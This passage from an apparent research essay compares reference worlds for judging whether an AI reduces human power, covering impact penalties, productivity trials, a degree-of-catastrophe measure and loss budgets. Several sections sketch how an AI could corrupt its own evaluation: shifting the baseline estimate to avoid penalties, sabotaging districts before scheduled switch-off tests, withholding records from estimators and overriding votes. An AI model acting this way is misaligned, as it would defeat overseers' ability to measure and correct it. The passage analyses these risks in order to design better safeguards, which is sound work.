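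Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to compare worlds only on the millions or billions of broad variables that their penalty covers. Two worlds with the same values for all these variables count as the same world, however their atoms are arranged. The list has to leave out anything tied too closely to the AI, such as its own electricity use, but could include the surrounding county's. The comparison only works before an AI has taken over the world, because after that the AI could hold every variable at its expected value.

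Lindner and colleagues reply that coarse features are not enough. The world is still chaotic, and the effects can show up in coarse features too, such as next month's weather. An advanced AI might also need to change how it represents the world to predict it better, and its designers would no longer control how coarse the features were. They conclude that the measure has to separate harmless changes from harmful ones. It usually doesn't matter if an AI changes the weather by moving around, but it would matter if the AI caused a hurricane.

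An index of human power would filter out some chance differences, because something like a change in the wind rarely affects what people can do. It would not filter out all of them, because a flood or a close election can greatly affect people's abilities.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe an election in which an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the breakfast should count as low impact because many small things could have changed the result. Their penalty therefore compares probabilities instead of single outcomes. Before breakfast, Alice's chance of winning was about the same with apricots as with biscuits, so the penalty is close to zero. Lindner and colleagues also favor comparing probabilities, averaged over every disturbance that did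 not come from the AI. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had built a working method on this idea.

Comparing probabilities works less well as AIs get better at prediction. An AI that could foresee the voter's reaction would know that serving apricots would get Alice elected and serving biscuits would get Bob elected, so it would be choosing the winner whichever it served. It would find similar effects in many of its other actions. Lindner and colleagues therefore expect the pressure toward inaction to be strongest in the most capable AIs. They reject making AIs worse at prediction, because an AI has to foresee its side effects to avoid them.

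Averaging also brings back the problem of luck, because it again treats the vase as 90 percent intact. A judge has to keep chance events the same in both worlds if the AI couldn't have affected them, and average over those that even its smallest movements could have changed. Which group an event belongs to can depend on when the comparison starts. A drought that was already under way last week belongs in both worlds if the comparison starts then, but it might never have happened if the comparison starts ten years ago, because by now all the weather would be different.

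### What conversations leave out

Many records show how people use AI, but they describe only the actual world. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Anthropic's consumer chatbot. For privacy reasons, they analyzed each conversation separately and usually couldn't observe what users valued or did afterwards, so they rated only the *potential* for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions, on a scale from none to severe. A Claude model did the rating, and more than 95 percent of its ratings on a test set were within one level of a human's.

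Among severe cases, potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three types, at 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1 percent of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, such as users regretting that they had sent a message the AI wrote for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actions against the user's values in 0.018 percent. They consider these rates a lower bound because many people who regret following an AI's advice never go back to tell it.

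None of these rates measures a difference from a world without the AI. Suppose a user suspects their colleagues of spying on them, and the AI agrees. Without the AI, the user might have dropped the idea, or might have found an online forum that encouraged it even more. The transcript would be identical in both cases. Comparing users with non-users would not isolate the AI's effect either, because people in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users submitted as feedback, but they could not tell whether the AI had changed or different people had started sending feedback.

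The study also measures something narrower than human power. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. For example, they don't consider someone who has GPS disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. Under the switch-off baseline, that loss could matter a great deal.

Transcripts are no better for measuring how much an AI helps. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used them to estimate how much time coding agents saved seven of its technical staff. It estimated that the agents made staff 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks where they used one. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real benefit, because someone who finishes certain tasks ten times faster probably does not produce ten times as much value.

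### Developers who misjudged their own baseline

Researchers can also ask people how they would have managed without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested the accuracy of such answers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen software developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, listed 246 real tasks. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task.

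Beforehand, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had shortened them by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. So a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 without it, but a developer who believed in the 20 percent saving would have guessed about 149. The developers misjudged how long their tasks would have taken without AI, even though they knew the work well and had just done many similar tasks without it.

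The slowdown result is now out of date, since it came from the AI tools of early 2025. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more value people produced, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR has doubts about these answers too. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group.

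The difference between speed and value comes from what people imagine doing without AI. A researcher who uses AI to build a data dashboard in an hour might have needed a week to build it by hand. But without AI, the researcher might never have built it, and would have spent the week on something more important. Without AI, people would do some work more slowly and replace other work with different tasks, but a question about speed covers only the slower work.

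### The disappearing no-AI group

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original study. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI among the returning developers and 4 percent less among the new ones, though both differences could be due to chance. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because the group working without AI had started to fall apart:

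- More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.
- Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.
- Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks for which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them.

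The missing people and tasks are probably those for which AI makes the most difference. Anyone who measures dependence on AI this way will have the same problem, because the most dependent people have the most reason not to take part. METR also expects such trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

Even with complete participation, testing developers without AI after they have used it for months would measure only the switch-off baseline, as with the Polish doctors on days when the AI was off. To measure the no-AI baseline, researchers would need developers who had never used AI and had kept practicing without it, and these are becoming hard to find.

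Researchers can run a trial without asking anyone to give up AI if they compare one AI with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone the same programming task. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But in such a trial the older model becomes the baseline. If researchers tested human power this way, and each new model left people slightly less capable than the last, every trial would find only a small loss, even if the total loss was large. An AI that took 3 percent of human power each year could pass fifty yearly reviews this way.

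### Trials, staggered introduction and forecasts

Randomized trials are the best way to find out how an AI affects individuals. Random assignment makes the groups with and without the AI alike on average, so a large difference between them is probably due to the AI. A trial can also measure people's abilities as well as their output. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of 573 consultants access to ChatGPT and training in using it for data science tasks outside their expertise. These consultants did better than the others on all three tasks, but no better when they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT. The power they gained would last only as long as their access to the AI. Liu and colleagues measured persistence as well as skill, and found that people who had lost their AI gave up more often than people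 who never had one.

But a trial covers a few goals over a short time, and both groups live in the same society. If AI makes elections less meaningful or weakens workers' bargaining position, it affects both groups. The trial would show no difference between them, even if everyone had lost half their power.

A *staggered introduction*, in which an AI reaches some places before others, can reveal effects on whole organizations or regions. Suppose the freight and grid AI had started in the northern province two years before it started in the southern one. Over those two years, human power fell from 60 to 54 in the north and from 60 to 57 in the south. If human power in the north would otherwise have followed the same path as in the south, it would have fallen to 57 without the AI, so the AI reduced it by 3 points.

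In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used this method on data from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times or not at all. After companies adopted AI agents, their engineers added 30 percent more code. The number of software issues they resolved did not clearly rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review, which took longer, with reviewers sending more work back for changes. They also found no significant change in employment. A trial of individual programmers would have missed the bottleneck in review. For the same reason, a judge can't measure a whole society's power by adding up what AI does for each person.

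The method assumes that early and late adopters would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by pointing out that companies take different amounts of time over security checks and legal approval, for reasons that probably have little to do with their growth. The assumption would be harder to defend for provinces if the north got the AI first because its grid was already failing. The method also assumes that the AI doesn't affect late adopters before they adopt it. If cheap northern freight put southern hauliers out of business, the southern figure of 57 would already include some of the AI's effects, and the estimate of 3 points would be wrong. Once every province has the AI, no comparison group is left.

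Forecasts are the only way to estimate what would happen in a whole society with no advanced AI, or in the years after a switch-off that nobody has tried, but they are also the hardest estimates to check. Before Becker and colleagues ran their trial, economics specialists predicted that AI would cut the developers' time by 39 percent, and machine learning specialists predicted 38 percent. The trial showed that both groups were wrong. For a whole society, someone could make a partial check possible by recording two forecasts before deployment, one of human power with the AI and one of human power without it. Ten years later, only the forecast for the path actually taken could be compared with reality, and a forecaster who got that one right may still have been wrong about the other.

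### Who does the estimating

Developers hold much of the evidence about what their AIs do, and they have an interest in what it shows. When METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, it concluded that the company's survey of how its staff used AI provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's size and the framing of its questions. Later that year, Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers can't redo the estimate themselves.

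The conflict of interest is sharper when the AI makes the estimate. Armstrong and Levinstein don't expect anyone to measure their billions of variables, and leave it to the AI to make its best estimate of the penalty. But an AI whose reward depends on an estimate can increase that reward by changing the estimate instead of its conduct. Suppose the freight and grid AI is penalized only for losses, and the estimate of its inaction baseline drops from 40 to 30. It can now take 20 points of power from people without a penalty, instead of 10. If a judge uses the same estimate, the AI's apparent contribution rises from 10 points to 20, although people's lives haven't changed. An AI penalized for every change would gain most from an estimate of exactly 50, because it would then appear to have had no effect.

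This could happen without the AI planning it. If developers use the same reward to train the part of the system that predicts the reference world, training will favor predictions that bring more reward over accurate ones. Developers can instead train a separate predictor for accuracy alone, or have people make the estimate.

An estimator separate from the AI still needs evidence, and an AI that runs freight and electricity controls much of it. The AI could stop keeping records of how well human operators handled emergencies, or give forecasters every report of a rival's progress and few reports of people's skills. Finalizing the estimate on the day of deployment would prevent this, but the estimate would leave out all later events unrelated to the AI.

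The operators could also test the predictions by switching the AI off for a day in randomly chosen districts. If the AI knew the schedule, it could let those districts run short of fuel the night before, so that every pause went badly. Unannounced pauses would make this harder, though the AI could still keep the whole grid fragile all the time. Even a pause the AI had not sabotaged would measure only the switch-off baseline.

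## Setting the threshold and using more than one reference world

Even with a reliable estimate of the reference world, a judge has to decide how far human power can fall below it before the loss counts as disempowerment. In the freight and grid example, human power is 15 points below the no-AI baseline of 65. If it were one point below, people would still have lost something, but few would call them disempowered. Marklund and colleagues make the same point with a robot that accidentally knocks over a vase. People would have been better off if nobody had deployed the robot, but the broken vase is not a catastrophe.

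### How much there was to lose

Marklund and colleagues measure the size of a loss by adding a second, lower reference point. *Baseline value*, V₀, is the value people can expect if nobody deploys the AI. *Orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. An AI's performance, V, is catastrophic to degree η (eta), a number from 0 to 1, if:

V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V₀

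The highest degree that an AI's performance reaches is therefore:

degree = (V₀ − V) / (V₀ − V⊥)

A degree of 0 means that the AI has done no net harm, and a degree of 1 means that it has made people as badly off as they would be in a world arranged without regard to them.

The scale stops at orthogonal value instead of the worst possible outcome because the usual worry is that an AI will pursue some other goal and harm people as a by-product. Marklund and colleagues compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals but much better for them than deliberate torture. If the scale extended to torture, the loss of civilization might count as only a moderate decline.

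Formally, the orthogonal course of events comes from the simplest probability distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe, and is independent of people's preferences. The baseline is correlated with those preferences because people have spent centuries improving the world and will continue to, and because they evolved to want things that Earth already had, such as oxygen.

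Earlier in the year, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set the lower point differently in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, as the best average result that a highly capable AI could produce while pursuing a goal chosen with no information about people. They later dropped this definition because it depends on what such an AI would do, which is hard to know. In the earlier paper's example, an AI maintains the software for an energy grid, and the upper reference point is the value of running the grid as people run it now. That matches the version of the freight and grid baseline in which people kept operating both networks, not the one with blackouts.

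### A gridworld and a city

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the definition with a gridworld, where the state of the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid. One randomly placed square is the best position and another is the worst. By the time an AI becomes available, people have moved the world close to the best square. Without the AI, they would move it one square closer on 80 percent of steps until it got there. Each step counts for 10 percent less than the one before.

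The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the position people have already reached and 3.7 from the progress they would make from there. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path chosen without knowing where the best and worst squares are is equally likely to pass near either one.

An AI that froze this world at its starting position would score 4.1, which is a catastrophe of degree 0.47 (3.7 divided by 7.8). A judge using the starting-state baseline would find no loss.

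Marklund and colleagues use the computer game *Minecraft*, in which players build with blocks, to argue that a fall to orthogonal value would be catastrophic in a richer world. In their example, someone spends a long time building a city, and then an AI joins to help. Suppose the game world is 1,000 blocks long, wide and high, with 440 kinds of block. Twelve symbols of Python, not counting the code that all such programs share, are enough to describe a distribution that makes every arrangement of blocks equally likely. An arrangement drawn from it would almost certainly contain no buildings or parks.

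The simplest distribution would also almost certainly contain no buildings shaped like giant spiders, which a player with a phobia of spiders would hate more than having no city. Marklund and colleagues think it very unlikely that any program of 12 symbols or fewer could describe either the real city or a city of spider-shaped buildings. Whatever the simplest distribution is, its value should therefore be far below that of the real city and far above the worst case.

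The argument is informal and depends on the programming language. If a language were designed so that its shortest program described the perfect city, orthogonal value would be the highest value possible. Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological and expect their argument to hold in all common ones. They prove that a simple distribution can't put much probability on complex states, but which states count as complex also depends on the language. They leave open whether there is a deeper reason why simple states are rarely desirable.

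The definition also makes sense only if the baseline is better than the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues describe a exception they call contrived, in which the world starts near the worst square and people keep making it worse. For human power, a bad baseline is easier to imagine. People under a totalitarian government might have a power of 8, when a world arranged without regard to them would leave them with 5. Losing one point would then be a loss of degree 0.33. A small loss would also have a high degree if a rival AI were about to take nearly everything, because people would have little left to lose in the reference world.

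### The degree of a loss of power

Applied by analogy to the freight and grid AI, the definition gives a figure for how serious the loss is. Take the no-AI baseline of 65, and suppose that people would have a power of 5 in a world arranged without regard to them:

degree = (65 − 50) / (65 − 5) = 0.25

People have lost a quarter of the power they had to lose, so the degree of loss is 0.25. The invented figure of 5 for human power in the orthogonal world matters little. If that world had no breathable air and human power there were 0, the degree would be 0.23. The choice of baseline matters more. The degree is 0.18 with the starting-state baseline of 60, and there is no loss with the inaction baseline of 40. For comparison, the AI that passed fifty yearly reviews while human power fell from 60 to 13 caused a loss of 0.85.

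The original definition, unlike this use of it, measures how well events satisfy the designer's preferences, so an AI that left people delighted but powerless might count as beneficial. It also assesses a way of designing AIs before anyone knows the result, by averaging over everything the designer is unsure of, including how to specify their own preferences. Oberman avoids averaging over possible preferences when measuring power, because the choice of probabilities is a known weak point in earlier theorems about AIs seeking power.

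Marklund and colleagues don't say how high the degree must be to count as a catastrophe, so the judge still has to choose a threshold. The degree also doesn't show whether people can recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats a catastrophe's immediate severity and its effect on humanity's future as separate questions. A loss of degree 0.25 that people could reverse within a year is much less serious than a permanent one. The paper adds that people could permanently lose meaningful influence through gradual institutional change without any catastrophe, so a threshold that only a sudden fall can trigger would miss some of the worst cases.

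### A margin of 2 percent

Turner and Collman agreed on a much stricter threshold for non-obstruction. For every goal in the set, people would have to be able to attain at least 98 percent of what they could with the AI off. The 2 percent margin gives people time to decide what they want. Collman expected that even if they took a few thousand years, they would lose less than 2 percent on any goal compared with pursuing it immediately.

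Against the no-AI baseline, this rule would require human power to be at least 63.7, so the freight and grid AI would fall far short. On Marklund and colleagues' scale, a 2 percent loss has a degree of only about 0.02. The margin is useful for excusing trivial losses, while the degree is useful for ranking serious ones. The margin also protects each goal separately, which a degree calculated from a single index does not.

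A percentage is meaningful only if the scale has a natural zero. The index of human power has one, because 0 means that people can achieve nothing. Utility functions usually don't. Adding 10,000 to every score leaves the preferences unchanged, but it turns a fall from 100 to 50 into a fall from 10,100 to 10,050, which passes the 98 percent test. The degree of catastrophe doesn't have this problem, because it is a ratio of two differences and the added amount cancels out.

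### Restarting the baseline

Some researchers have tried to improve the baseline. For example, Krakovna suggested restarting the inaction baseline at each task reward, in a 2020 post published as Vika. Krakovna clarified in the comments that the new reference world keeps changing as it would if the AI did nothing from then on, because a frozen reference would bring back the incentive to interfere.

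Each time the baseline restarts, the AI also has to predict the delayed effects of its earlier actions. Suppose the freight and grid AI dismisses its human operators while building a railway, and the baseline restarts when the railway opens. Without such a prediction, the operators' loss of skill over the next ten years would never count against the AI.

Small losses can build up if restarts are frequent. Suppose an AI takes 1 percent of people's remaining power each year, and the baseline restarts with each five-year project, during which the AI may cause a loss of up to 5 percent. People lose 4.9 percent of their power during each project, so the AI always passes, but after fifty years they have lost almost 40 percent. If the baseline restarted every ten years instead, the AI would fail the first time.

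### Competent defaults

Another change is to replace the no-op with a simple policy that can do the job, such as the trained one that Turner suggested. The AI would then look for improvements on that policy. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe, although this takes time and is not always feasible. They think researchers have to solve this problem before using impact penalties on tasks that need continuous control, such as driving.

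Suppose the society's old scheduling software could have run both networks, and human power would now be 45 if it had. The freight and grid AI would then have added 5 points instead of 10. A more competent default makes the test harder to pass, so a developer has an interest in choosing a weak one. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* makes the defaults part of a contract. For an AI about to send an email, the default might be saving a draft. Because the contract fixes the default, the operator can't switch to a more favorable one after seeing the result.

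Learning the default from a trusted person's behavior is also risky. Developers of leading language models already do something similar when they train a model to earn reward but penalize it for straying far from an earlier version that only predicts text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that such a penalty may fail to control an advanced AI if the default is a prediction of what a trusted person would do. A predictor that is unsure about the person must give some probability to things the person would never do, and a capable AI can exploit this. The systems they studied were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but an experiment with a language model suggested the problem could matter in practice. They propose a stricter principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

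### Handing decisions back to people

Kosoy's 2021 baseline, which Marklund and colleagues describe as closely related to their own, is a world where the AI delegates every decision to the user. Judged by the user's own beliefs, the AI must not make things worse than they would be in that world. An AI can always satisfy this rule by delegating everything.

Relying on the user's beliefs creates a loophole, because the AI could make the user more optimistic without improving their prospects. Kosoy sketches a solution in which the AI can choose only among things the user might plausibly have done anyway, and only for short periods before it checks the user's assessment again.

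Human power under delegation also depends on when the delegation starts. If the freight and grid AI had delegated every decision to people since deployment, they would have kept their skills, and human power would be 40. If it began delegating today, human power would fall to 20, as it would if the AI were switched off.

### A budget for losses

None of these defaults stops small losses from adding up when the comparison keeps restarting. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* adds a limit on the total by giving the AI a budget. Each action uses up some of the budget according to how much more loss it risks than the default would. If a cautious estimate of that amount exceeds what is left, the system blocks the action, replaces it with the default or asks a person. Splitting a harmful action into many small ones doesn't use less of the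 budget, as long as they all count toward it.

The paper is about insuring AI agents, but the same accounting could protect human power. Suppose the AI that takes 3 percent of human power each year has a budget of 5 points. It uses about 3.5 points in the first two years. The third year's loss of 1.7 points would exceed the budget, so human power stays at about 56 instead of falling to 13.

The guarantee fails if the estimates are too low, or if the AI can spread its actions over several budgets or act through other agents. Helpful actions don't refill the budget, so even an AI that repaired all its damage would eventually use up the budget. Once that happened, an AI running a power grid would have to use its default or ask a person about every risky action, which is safe only if the default or the person can keep the power on.

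### Requiring an AI to pass two tests

An AI can meet the inaction baseline even if it stands by while people lose power, and it can meet the starting-state baseline even if it keeps them from gaining power they would otherwise have gained. An obvious remedy is to require human power to be at least as high as in both reference worlds. The table shows what this would require of the freight and grid AI, and of an AI in a society where human power would have risen to 90 without it.

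| Human power without the AI | Level at deployment | Level needed to pass both tests | Level needed to pass at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Rises to 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 |

Whether the AI passes both tests always depends on the higher reference. This works well in the improving society, where the AI can no longer pass by holding people at 60. In the declining society, the rule is the same as the starting-state baseline, so the AI has a reason to sabotage rivals and reopen railways that voters closed. Requiring the AI to pass only one test removes that incentive but lets it stand by or hold people back.

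Adding two penalties doesn't help either. If each penalty counts every change, the total for the freight and grid AI is the distance from 40 plus the distance from 60. That total is 20 at every level from 40 to 60, so the penalties give the AI no reason to prefer 60 to 40.

The two tests are more useful when a failure prompts the AI to ask people a question instead of triggering an automatic penalty. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high impact penalty as a sign that the AI should ask its designer for feedback. An AI that passed the inaction test but failed the starting-state test could report that people were losing power for reasons other than its own actions, and ask whether they wanted help. People could then let it stop a drought but not reverse a vote. They would still have to rely on the AI to describe the situation honestly.

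### Six cases

The final table applies each baseline to an AI that is penalized for deviating from it. The measure of deviation covers each human ability separately and counts gains as well as losses. The AI predicts delayed effects and isn't penalized for small deviations. The inaction baseline assumes that nobody ever switched the AI on.

The cases are:

- a pandemic that the AI did not cause but could stop
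- a rival AI that is taking power from people
- a bridge that the AI built, which villagers now rely on and the AI could remove
- a slow loss, in which the AI takes 3 percent of human power each year
- dependence, in which people lose the skills to manage without the AI
- a vote to close a railway, which people would have held even without the AI

"Passive" means the AI has no reason to prevent or repair the loss. "Interventionist" means it has a reason to fight other AIs or override people's choices. "Offsetting" means it has a reason to undo its own good work. "Acceptable" means its incentive matches what most people would want.

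| Baseline | Pandemic | Rival AI | Bridge | Slow loss | Dependence | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | Acceptable | Interventionist | Offsetting | Acceptable | Acceptable | Interventionist |
| Inaction | Passive | Passive | Offsetting | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Stepwise | Passive | Passive | Acceptable | Passive | Passive | Acceptable |
| Switch-off | Passive | Passive | Acceptable | Passive | Passive | Acceptable |
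| No-AI | Passive | Interventionist | Offsetting | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Inaction, restarted after each task | Passive | Passive | Acceptable | Passive | Passive | Acceptable |

If the measure counted only losses, the offsetting entries would become passive, because the AI would have no reason to remove the bridge or keep it. A competent default would change the pandemic column only if the default policy included fighting the pandemic. A loss budget would make the slow-loss column acceptable for the stepwise baseline, but would not give the AI a reason to restore skills people had already lost.
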